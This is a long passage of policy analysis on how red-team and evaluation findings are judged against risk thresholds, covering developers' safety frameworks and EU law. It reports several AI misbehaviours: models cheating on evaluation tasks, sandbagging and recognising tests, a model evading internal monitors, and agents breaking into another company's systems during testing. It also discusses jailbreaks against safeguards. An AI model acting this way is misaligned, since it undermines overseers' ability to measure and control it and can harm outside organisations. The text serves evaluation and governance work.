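Whether a finding crosses a threshold depends most obviously on the scoring rule. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which tests filters on a model's inputs and outputs, uses an unusually exact rule. Testers look for a single method that gets answers to eight harmful questions. An answer succeeds if it earns at least half the score that a model without safeguards would earn, and a method is a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeds on more than five of the eight. A method that gets half-complete answers to six questions therefore counts, while one that gets complete answers to only five does not. Any such line is partly arbitrary, so it belongs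 in the plan before anyone reads the answers. A language model grades the answers here, as it often does in large tests, so the plan also has to cover how people check the grader. UK AISI, for example, calibrated its automatic graders against scores from human experts.

For uplift, the plan has to name a baseline. The usual method is to give one group the model and another group only existing tools, such as internet search, and compare how well they do. UK AISI says the designers must decide how expert the people in the comparison will be, whether they can use the internet, how long they will have and whether they will have a reason to do well. A comparison group that does not try hard will make the model look more dangerous than it is. People have disagreed about the right baseline for real models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

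Evaluators should state how much effort went into a test, because more effort usually improves results. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a UK AISI test of hacking skills in which raising the model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models process) improved performance by up to 59 per cent. Performance was still rising at the highest budget, so the score was a lower limit on what the model could do. A developer that had stopped at 10 million tokens might have wrongly placed the model below a threshold. OpenAI adds that too large a budget can exaggerate the danger, and recommends matching the budget to the attacker being considered. It also recommends reporting the expected cost of each success, since an attack that rarely works may still be practical if attempts are cheap.

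A result applies only to the version tested. UK AISI found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5's safeguards after six hours of expert work, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem, and that its own red teaming confirmed the launch version blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks. UK AISI could not verify this for the final configuration. The outside evidence therefore came from a different set of safeguards than the one OpenAI decided to release. A plan can reduce this problem by listing the changes that require a new test, such as a different filter or access to new tools.

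The last step is to set a safety margin. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models requires developers to allow for the limitations and uncertainties of their assessments when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, according to Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026). In the invented example, the regulator might suspect that real attackers are up to three times as successful as the testers, though that factor is itself a judgement. The company would then have to show a rate of 0.17 per cent among its testers, which takes about 1,800 failures instead of 600.

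### When the scoring rule decides the result

In June 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and got three very different results from the same data (METR, 2026). A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. A long time horizon is evidence that a model could carry out AI research on its own, which one of OpenAI's capability thresholds covers.

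GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same basic set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR treated such cases.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
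|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

If the threshold had been 40 hours, a working week, the best estimate for the model would be well below it under METR's standard rule, although the upper end of the interval would just reach it. Under either of the other rules, the model would be above the threshold.

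None of these rules is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, since it might have solved the task honestly if it had not found a shortcut first. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR considered none of the three figures robust.

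METR nevertheless concluded that the model did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This judgement was reasonable and METR was open about its basis, but the scoring rule it had set in advance did not settle the matter. A test plan also needs to state when a measurement is void and what happens then. A cautious plan would treat the model as above the threshold until somebody had a better measurement. Without such a provision, the evaluator has to fall back on general impressions when a fixed threshold would be most useful.

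According to OpenAI's playbook, METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Reviewers read the successes, found that some came from exploiting the test, and reduced the estimate to about 6 hours. OpenAI recommends that evaluators check for this every time and report which successes they disqualified, why, and how much the result changed. It also recommends that they look for errors that understate a model's abilities, such as unsolvable tasks or refusals.

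### Models that recognise a test

Running more trials reduces random error, but not error that pushes every trial the same way. A likely source of such error is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use and behave differently as a result. An aware model might act more safely than it otherwise would, or deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous skills, which evaluators call sandbagging.

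Apollo Research, a third-party evaluator that specialises in AI deception, worked with OpenAI to measure how speculation about being tested affects the behaviour of o3, a model that writes out its reasoning before it acts. Its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent when researchers removed passages in which o3 speculated that it was in a test, and fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent when they inserted such passages. A test of the unedited model could therefore have understated the problem by almost half, and running it 60,000 times would have made the estimate more precise without correcting that error.

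A model's awareness that it is being tested can also make a good result hard to interpret. OpenAI reports that Apollo told GPT-5.5, in effect, that high scores might lead the developer to remove its knowledge or block its release. The model answered correctly anyway, which suggests that it was not sandbagging. But in 52 per cent of these samples, its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none of the control samples. The model may not sandbag, or it may have answered correctly because it recognised the test. OpenAI is right that readers are better off knowing about both the correct answers and the signs of suspicion, but this test would not clearly show whether the model had crossed a threshold that depended on it.

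Reading a model's reasoning reveals only the suspicions of being tested that it writes down. Apollo Research reports that when Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview, it found signs of unstated awareness of testing in 6.5 per cent of cases, while the model stated such awareness in only 0.8 per cent. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, warns that even this partial view may disappear if competition pushes developers towards models that do not reason in readable text. It recommends minimum standards to prevent that.

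In its work on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR found the model's open cheating somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had detected and reported the bad behaviour and would probably have caught worse. If a later model behaved much better, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. A better test result would then be weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. METR thinks ordinary pre-release testing can't settle whether a model has really improved or is avoiding detection, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

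Even a model that does not suspect it is being tested may behave differently outside the test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, which studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very hard to ensure that results reveal much beyond the test settings. Anka Reuel, who researches evaluations at Stanford, said that results vary more as evaluators move from single models to systems of several agents.

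### How access limits what a result can show

An evaluator may find nothing because they could not look in the right place. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, argue that outside evaluators often have too little access, information and time, and therefore miss dangers. Someone who can test only the public product, for instance, may not know whether the model failed at a dangerous task because it lacked the ability or because a filter blocked the attempt. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access and match them to the standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's Code of Practice.

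| Level | Access to the model | Information and time | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: send queries and read outputs and reasoning, including from versions without safety training or filters | Basic facts about training data, safeguards and the developer's own tests; at least 20 business days | Best practice |
| AL2 | Grey-box: also see the probabilities behind each output and train the model further on chosen data | Also how the developer ran its tests and configured the system; at least 20 business days | State of the art |
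| AL3 | White-box: also inspect and alter the model's internal activity | Also full internal test reports and details of the training data; more than 20 business days | More innovative |

Higher levels of access address some of the statistical problems. An evaluator with black-box access who wants to measure how often a model gives a rare answer must keep asking until it appears. Grey-box access shows the probabilities the model assigned to its outputs, which gives a more precise estimate from fewer samples. Further training can bring out abilities that ordinary prompts do not, and access to internal activity allows the kind of check that revealed unstated awareness in Mythos Preview.

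Greater access may expose trade secrets or details of safeguards that would help attackers, and it takes up the developer's staff time. Extra testing time can also leave evaluators with an outdated version, because a model may change considerably in the 20 business days before its release. Charnock and colleagues think companies could manage the risks of AL2 today with controlled interfaces and confidentiality agreements. They found no case of outsiders testing a closed model at AL3. Access has often fallen short of even the first level. Claude Sonnet 4.5's external evaluators, for example, had about a week.

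In May 2026, Apollo Research called for evaluators to get more access to models. To test whether humans might lose control of a model, it said, evaluators need at least the model's raw reasoning, its internal activity, versions with fewer safeguards and the ability to train it further. It also proposed that outside evaluators be able to use the same methods as a developer's own staff, such as suppressing a model's awareness of being tested, unless the developer can show that they don't need to. Apollo carries out such evaluations and stands to gain from better access, but the o3 experiment supports its argument, since nobody could have run it without editing the model's reasoning.

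By September, Apollo Research no longer considered access to the finished model enough. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that severe risks can arise while a company is still using a model internally, and that they depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. It therefore proposes that evaluators work inside the company with an employee's access. METR made a similar proposal in October, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). OpenAI's playbook promises less access. It offers reasoning traces where evaluators need them to assess deception or awareness, and otherwise focuses on what evaluators should report: the claim and version they tested, the budget, and the checks they made.

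In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-like access. On 16 November the company signed agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes this as valuable work that nobody forced on OpenAI, but argues that it does not meet the promise. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, reports that Apollo will work inside the company for four months, but that OpenAI may withhold information on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility, and will choose which staff Apollo can speak to. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed.

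Such limits reduce what a clean result can support, though the findings still have value. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests building each assessment around specific safety claims that the evaluators try to verify or disprove. This makes it clear which conclusions are affected by missing access. For example, suppose the claim is that the company's monitors cover every internal use of a model. If the evaluators could examine only the uses that the company selected, they can report on those uses but must leave the claim unverified.

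## Should developers set their own thresholds?

Developers wrote most of the thresholds that evaluators now test against. In Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to publish thresholds for intolerable risk and to set them "with input from trusted actors", as Newman, Raman and colleagues report in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (2025). The promise doesn't require those actors' approval, so a company could consult its government, reject the advice and still keep this part of the promise.

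The promise led developers to publish frontier safety frameworks, policies that state each developer's thresholds for severe risks and what it will do when a model reaches them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, found 12 such frameworks. Another six signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not published one. (The list of signatories had grown since the summit.) Lawmakers in Europe and California now require these frameworks, but companies still set their own thresholds.

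### What the frameworks require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own improvement. Each has two capability thresholds. A model at the "High" level significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and a model at the "Critical" level creates a new kind of threat without precedent. In cybersecurity, a model is High if, for example, it can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can do either of two things:

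- find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, without human help
- devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

Before deploying a model, OpenAI runs automated tests, each with an "indicative threshold", a score set in advance that suggests the model may have reached one of these levels. OpenAI can follow these tests with slower work such as expert red teaming. It makes the decision by "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, so no score determines it alone.

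A model rated High needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before OpenAI deploys it. A model rated Critical needs them during development too, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had not specified those safeguards when it published the framework, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI is also supposed to choose a measure of effectiveness and a minimum level for each safeguard. That minimum would be a safeguard criterion, but the framework gives no figure for it.

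Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) has four capability thresholds. The first covers known chemical and biological weapons, and the second covers new ones. The third covers AI systems that could sabotage the organisations relying on them, and the fourth covers systems that could automate the work of top research teams. A model reaches the threshold for known weapons if it significantly helps people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain a potentially catastrophic weapon and deploy it. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold.

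For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it plans to do regardless of its rivals and what it thinks the whole industry should do. For known weapons, it plans to keep its protections at least as strong as they are now. These protections include filters, access controls, red teaming and rewards for outsiders who report jailbreaks. It recommends that the industry provide a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but does not guarantee it.

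Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels and sets lower alert thresholds as an early warning. Newman and colleagues describe a case from March 2025, when Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview had passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks. The concern was a model that could significantly assist high-impact attacks, perhaps by cutting the resources they need to a tenth or less. Google thought a revised model might reach the critical level within months, so it sped up its work on mitigations and began putting a response plan in place. The alert gave Google a safety margin by prompting these preparations before the danger had arrived. It is harder to predict what Google would do at the critical level itself. Stelling and colleagues found that its framework relies more heavily than Meta's on discretionary wording, such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

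### How much companies have committed themselves to

Stelling and colleagues at the risk-management group SaferAI scored all 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. They took the criteria from an earlier proposal that adapts practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0 per cent on a criterion it did not mention, 25 per cent on one it covered partially and in little detail, and 100 per cent on one it met to the highest standard. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Two researchers scored the frameworks first, and two others checked the scores for consistency.

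Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33. Google DeepMind scored 20 per cent, the median was 18, and Cohere scored lowest with 8. A company that matched the highest score on every criterion would have scored 51 per cent, so the companies could improve a great deal just by adopting one another's practices.

Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining its risk tolerance, the maximum risk it will accept. Many frameworks use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without tying them to anything an outsider could measure. If a company does not state its tolerance, outsiders may not notice when it becomes willing to accept more risk.

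The companies did even worse on finding risks that nobody has listed yet, with all 12 scoring between 0 and 10 per cent. Amazon and G42, a technology company from the United Arab Emirates, indicate that red teaming may reveal new risks, but no company describes a process for discovering them or promises to update its risk models with red-team findings. If testers discover a danger outside the listed categories, they have no threshold to judge it by, and no company has promised to set one.

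The risks a developer chooses to track determine which red-team findings can be compared with a threshold. In 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from the categories its framework tracks, saying that the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm. It handles political manipulation through its usage rules instead. Google DeepMind's framework does cover harmful manipulation. Testers who found that a model was unusually good at manipulating people could therefore compare the finding with a severe-risk threshold at Google DeepMind but not at OpenAI.

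These scores measure what companies promise, so a careful company that publishes little would score worse than a careless one with a detailed framework. The group AI Lab Watch, which also considers evidence beyond the frameworks, gave Meta 5 per cent, whereas Stelling and colleagues gave it 21 per cent. SaferAI had also helped G42 write its framework, which came third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish the reasoning behind every score, so readers can check it. They scored Anthropic's policy as it stood before its rewrite in February 2026.

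### GPT-6 Astra reaches a threshold

OpenAI first put its Critical level for cybersecurity to real use in the summer of 2026. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the level. The company responded by tightening security, monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, and pausing any internal work on it that did not meet the new requirements.

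Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, one kind of training, for the latest models the company intended to deploy. OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. The threshold was only part of the reason. OpenAI was also strengthening its research environments because, in July, its agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, while taking a cybersecurity test. Of the new precautions, monitoring alone added roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covered.

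On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared that Astra had reached the Critical level. The model had scored 100 per cent on a public test of exploiting known software flaws. OpenAI suspected that it had seen some of the flaws in training, so the company built a new test from 20 recently disclosed ones. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led sessions, it found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. This evidence matches the wording of the threshold fairly closely, though OpenAI named no score that would have settled whether Astra had reached it.

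OpenAI released the model two days later, 27 days after its first warning. Its framework requires safeguards for a model labelled Critical, and allowed the release once OpenAI judged those safeguards sufficient. OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards might also interrupt ordinary users' legitimate work by mistake.

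The decision to release therefore depended on the safeguards, and OpenAI published their test results without saying what results would have been too poor for release. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but if attempts were independent, someone who made ten would have a 59 per cent chance of getting past the refusals at least once (1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59). This person would then face filters, monitoring and the risk of losing the account, so the real chance of success should be lower, though OpenAI did not say by how much.

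The evidence on monitoring was also mixed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when researchers told it to try. In other tests, the model was less likely than its predecessor to break security rules. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing both results, but a reader cannot tell how it weighed them or what result would have led it to withhold the model.

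It is also hard to say whether OpenAI followed its own rule. The framework required it to halt development until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. OpenAI paused some training and continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. Whether this complied with the framework depends on when the standard existed, which was for OpenAI to decide. In 2025 OpenAI had also written that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. On 18 August, when Astra may already have been Critical, OpenAI was still planning the update, and the 1 September announcement applied the 2025 wording. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out safeguards for each stage from research to public release.

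OpenAI did publish numerical thresholds for biology, where Astra did not reach the Critical level. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives an indicative threshold for each of four tests in which the model must predict laboratory results.

| What the model predicts | Indicative threshold | Astra's best score |
|---|---|---|
| How well variants of a virus used as a research tool assemble | 0.600 | 0.528 |
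| How mutations change the working of a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| How well bat coronaviruses enter the cells of various mammals | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| How a virus that infects bacteria evolves with its host (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

OpenAI calls all four figures preliminary. It chose the last three itself after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, the kind of input the Seoul commitments asked for. The figures are also far from a limit on risk. Being able to predict the behaviour of a human protein does not by itself make a model dangerous, and OpenAI gives no estimate of how much a model scoring 0.60 would add to the chance of an attack.

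### Anthropic changes its commitment

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, listed capability levels and the safeguards each would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this policy with its current one, which separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following those recommendations unilaterally.

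The first of Anthropic's (2026) three reasons for the change was that its thresholds had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic had added the safeguards as a precaution, but the uncertain evidence did little to persuade other companies or governments to act.

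The other two reasons concerned what one company can do alone. Anthropic had hoped that governments would step in as models became more dangerous, but they had moved slowly. Some of the safeguards Anthropic had planned for later levels might also be impossible without help. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which says that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic could technically have kept its promise by setting easy requirements for the higher levels, but it rejected this option as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

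These reasons rest on Anthropic's argument that if a careful company pauses while its competitors carry on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the world may be less safe. The argument is serious, but Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen, which means it gave up its promise to pause before competition had tested that promise.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by a member of Anthropic's staff, points out that the company could always revise its policy, and that earlier versions warned it might do so if rivals made no similar commitments. The author admits that people could easily have thought the old policy was binding. OpenAI has a comparable clause, which lets it lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protection, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, stays more protective than the rival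 and does not meaningfully raise the overall risk.

Anthropic has replaced the old promise with public goals, against which it will grade its own progress, and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. These reports must address any gap between Anthropic's safeguards and its recommendations for the industry, and outside experts must review them in some circumstances. Outsiders will learn more about the risks than before, but they have less assurance that Anthropic will stop if the risks are too high.

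### The case for outside limits

A developer that sets its own threshold has a conflict of interest, because it earns revenue if a model passes and loses money to delay if the model fails. In Astra's case, OpenAI wrote the threshold, judged the evidence, decided that the safeguards were good enough and sold the product. Outsiders therefore have little reason to rely on its decision, even if it was right. The case of Elon Musk's company xAI is more worrying. Stelling and colleagues report that its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, that its model Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks, and that the final version of August 2025 contained no such thresholds. xAI may have removed them for a reason unrelated to Grok 4's results, but an outside body would at least have asked for that reason.

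Thresholds that companies write separately are also hard to compare. OpenAI's High level in biology requires meaningful help for a novice in creating a known threat. Anthropic's nearest equivalent also requires help with deploying the weapon, and a potential for catastrophic damage. A model that could help a novice make a small amount of a known poison, and do no more, might cross OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's. For AI that speeds up AI research, one of OpenAI's tests for the Critical level is whether the company achieves a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. Anthropic's threshold can apply when the pace of progress doubles. A company that had tripled its pace through automation could therefore cross Anthropic's threshold without meeting OpenAI's test.

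Newman and colleagues add that private companies should not be the only ones to decide what is safe enough, because everyone bears these risks. Makers of food and medicines do not have the final say on whether their products are safe. They cite a survey of AI experts in which thresholds for intolerable risk were among the highest-rated measures. Some experts commented that the effectiveness of these thresholds may depend on legitimate third parties identifying them. Newman and colleagues do not count industry associations as independent, because the leading developers provide nearly all of the associations' money.

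Anthropic's own reasoning also supports limits set by outsiders. If a company that keeps to a strict threshold would fall too far behind rivals that ignore it, a threshold that binds all of them would solve this problem. Anthropic accepts this and writes that third parties should probably decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and which of those arguments are adequate.

### What outsiders would find difficult

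Developers know their models best. OpenAI recently retired a biology test after reading transcripts of the model's attempts. In each task, the model had to pick which of five proteins would bind to a target, without being told that only one would. Some versions of the model inferred this from a name in the test environment. A regulator that had written this test into a rule but had no access to the transcripts might have kept using it.

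Tests also become outdated quickly. OpenAI has dropped the evaluations it used to identify High cyber capability, because its models now score too high on them for the results to be informative. Anthropic revised its policy four times between February and July 2026, which is more often than most regulators could change a rule.

A common standard may lead companies to do the minimum. If a regulator had required in 2025 what the median company then promised, the requirement would have scored 18 per cent on Stelling and colleagues' scale, about half of Anthropic's score. Companies that had gone further would have had an excuse to do less. Voluntary policies spread good practice for a time. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one. But xAI's missing thresholds and Anthropic's abandoned promise show that voluntary standards can also weaken.

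A government might also choose a laxer limit than the companies would. Anthropic complains that policy has shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth, and a government body under that pressure could approve a high level of risk and make it look legitimate. That is a reason to protect its independence and require it to publish its reasoning. Leaving the choice with companies does not avoid the problem, because they face commercial pressure.

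### Dividing the work

The objections about knowledge and speed apply mainly to tests. A limit on risk can stay the same while models and tests change, and setting one requires judging what society will tolerate, which developers have no special expertise in. This suggests a compromise, close to what Koessler and colleagues propose, in which a public body sets the tolerable level of risk and developers translate it into thresholds and tests.

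Suppose such a body had ruled, before anyone tested Astra, that a model may add no more than one serious cyberattack on critical systems in ten years. To release the model, OpenAI would have had to estimate how many people would try to misuse it, what share of them would get past all the safeguards, and how much the model would then help them. It could not have made any of these estimates from a refusal rate on a set of jailbreaks, so it would have had to run different tests or admit that it could not show compliance. The public would have learned more from those tests or that admission than from the statement that OpenAI had "sufficiently" minimised the risk.

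But a developer that translates the public limit into a safeguard criterion can still control how strict that criterion is. In the earlier invented example, reducing the assumed number of capable attackers from 200 to 20 relaxed the criterion from 0.5 to 5 per cent. A company under pressure to launch could make that reduction without changing the public limit. The public body should therefore also set, or at least approve, the most influential assumptions. It could use government intelligence to help estimate the number of attackers.

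The scoring rules need outside approval for a similar reason. Fazelpour, Hadfield-Menell and Belli (*Red Teaming AI*, 2024) note that someone must decide whether an AI-generated weapon recipe would work, and how long an attack must go on before it counts as a failure. They warn that vague tests let companies certify themselves and control how they are held accountable. If OpenAI could choose how long testers keep trying, it could influence whether its safeguards met a limit that someone else had set.

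The compromise works less well where nobody can connect a test to a risk. OpenAI could not use a limit on deaths per year to check whether 0.60 is the right threshold for its protein test, because any calculation linking the two would be mostly guesswork. In such cases the public body would do better to approve the capability threshold directly, with a margin of safety, and to require a published reason for every change. It could easily accept OpenAI's reason for retiring its flawed biology test. Astra had scored zero on that test, far below the old trigger of 30 per cent, so the company was not retiring it to avoid reaching the trigger.

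Approval need not hold up every release. The 27 days between OpenAI's first warning about Astra and the launch would be a short time to review a whole framework, but the body could approve the assumptions and scoring rules before the model existed, then examine only the results and any late changes. To discourage developers from doing only the minimum, it could add a duty like the British one to reduce risk further unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

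Companies can try part of this without waiting for a law. Anthropic suggests that, in the short run, standards bodies or auditors could review developers' safety arguments and enforce high standards by voluntary agreement. A developer could go further by publishing the level of risk it considers tolerable and promising not to raise that level without the consent of an outside body it does not fund.

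## What do laws and governments require?

A company's own risk threshold is firmly binding only if someone else can enforce it. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that cover the most capable AI models, while the US federal government relies on voluntary arrangements. In each case, the consequences of a red-team finding depend on who sets the threshold, who judges the finding, what the developer must then do, and what sanction it faces if it doesn't.

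### The European Union's acceptance criteria

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The Act states these duties broadly, so the European Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of a more detailed Code of Practice, which companies may sign as a way of complying. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The code's rules on severe risks are in its safety and security chapter, which is reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

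Each signatory writes its own "systemic risk acceptance criteria", the rules it will use to decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. These must cover at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over a model. For each danger, the company must define measurable tiers of risk that are based at least partly on what the model can do, including at least one tier the model has not reached. The tiers are therefore capability thresholds, though a company may add estimates of risk. The company must also explain why its tiers keep the risk acceptable and which safeguards it would need at each one.

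The fixed list covers risks that voluntary frameworks can leave out. OpenAI's framework no longer covers persuasion, but the company signed the Code, so it needs measurable tiers for the manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

Before releasing a model, a signatory goes through four steps:

1. It identifies the risks and writes scenarios of how each could lead to harm.
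2. It tests the model, for example by red teaming, and estimates the probability and severity of each harm.
3. It compares the results with its criteria, leaving a safety margin.
4. If a risk is unacceptable, it adds safeguards, restricts or withholds the model as necessary, and then assesses the risk again.

The Code requires evaluators to be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the attackers in the scenario. They must also test safeguards against jailbreaks to the extent that the company relies on them. The safety margin must allow for tests that understate the model's abilities, later improvements in the model, and attackers who get around its protections.

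A signatory to the Code may proceed only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. It makes that determination itself, and the Code sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk. The signatory may estimate the risk as a range of probabilities and a range of damage in euros, or simply rate it "moderate" or "critical".

Under the Code, the invented company whose testers got three dangerous answers about pathogens in 200 attempts would have to include that finding in its estimate of biological risk and compare the estimate with its own tiers. If it decided to release the model, it would have to send a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must contain a detailed justification for the decision, the size of the safety margin, and the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. It must also give all the relevant test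 results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office could then read some of the model's answers itself instead of relying on the company's summary.

The company would have to send the AI Office this report by the day of release, or, if the Office accepted an interim version, send the full one up to 15 business days later. It could release the model without waiting for a reply, so the EU has no equivalent here of the approval a medicine needs before sale. The AI Office might not start examining a finding until the public is already using the model.

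After release, a signatory must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the report's justification. A newly discovered universal jailbreak would probably qualify. The signatory must also send an update for its most capable models at least every six months, with a few exceptions.

### The role of external evaluators

Signatories also promise to have independent external evaluators test a model before release. A company may do without them if the model is similarly safe or safer than one it has already assessed, or if it searched early and could not find anyone qualified. In the second case, it must account for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The company chooses the evaluators but has to explain its choice to the AI Office.

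The Code requires enough time for competent testing and gives at least 20 business days as an example of what suits most risks. NPR reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate GPT-6 Astra but had only four. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment. This does not prove a breach, because 20 days is an example and the Code allows for different methods. But it suggests that a requirement for "adequate" time gives an evaluator little to insist on when a launch is near. NPR adds that the AI Act itself only recommends outside evaluators, so a developer that had not signed the Code could argue that it needs none.

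After release, signatories must give a suitable number of external evaluators free access to the model, to its reasoning where available, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories must not retaliate against these evaluators, by legal or technical means, for testing the model or publishing what they find. In return, the evaluators must follow certain rules, such as not using findings to threaten anyone. A signatory can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days. These protections cover evaluators a signatory has admitted under its published criteria, but not someone who tests a model uninvited and finds a jailbreak.

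### What the Commission can enforce

The Commission had little power to enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, require corrective measures and impose fines, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million.

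The European Commission can also overrule a developer's judgement. *Article 93* allows it to request safeguards if its evaluation of a model has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level". It may also ask the provider to restrict the model's sale, withdraw it or recall it. If the provider offers during talks to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding. None of these powers depends on a numerical limit, so the Commission would have to decide case by case what risk is intolerable.

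The European Commission made its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One group of requests covered safety, security, external evaluations and monitoring after release. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can test a model itself.

In October the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents that summer in which their models had broken into other organisations' systems during testing. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such incidents. According to Punto Informatico, some argue that it applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as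 the official said had happened with Hugging Face.

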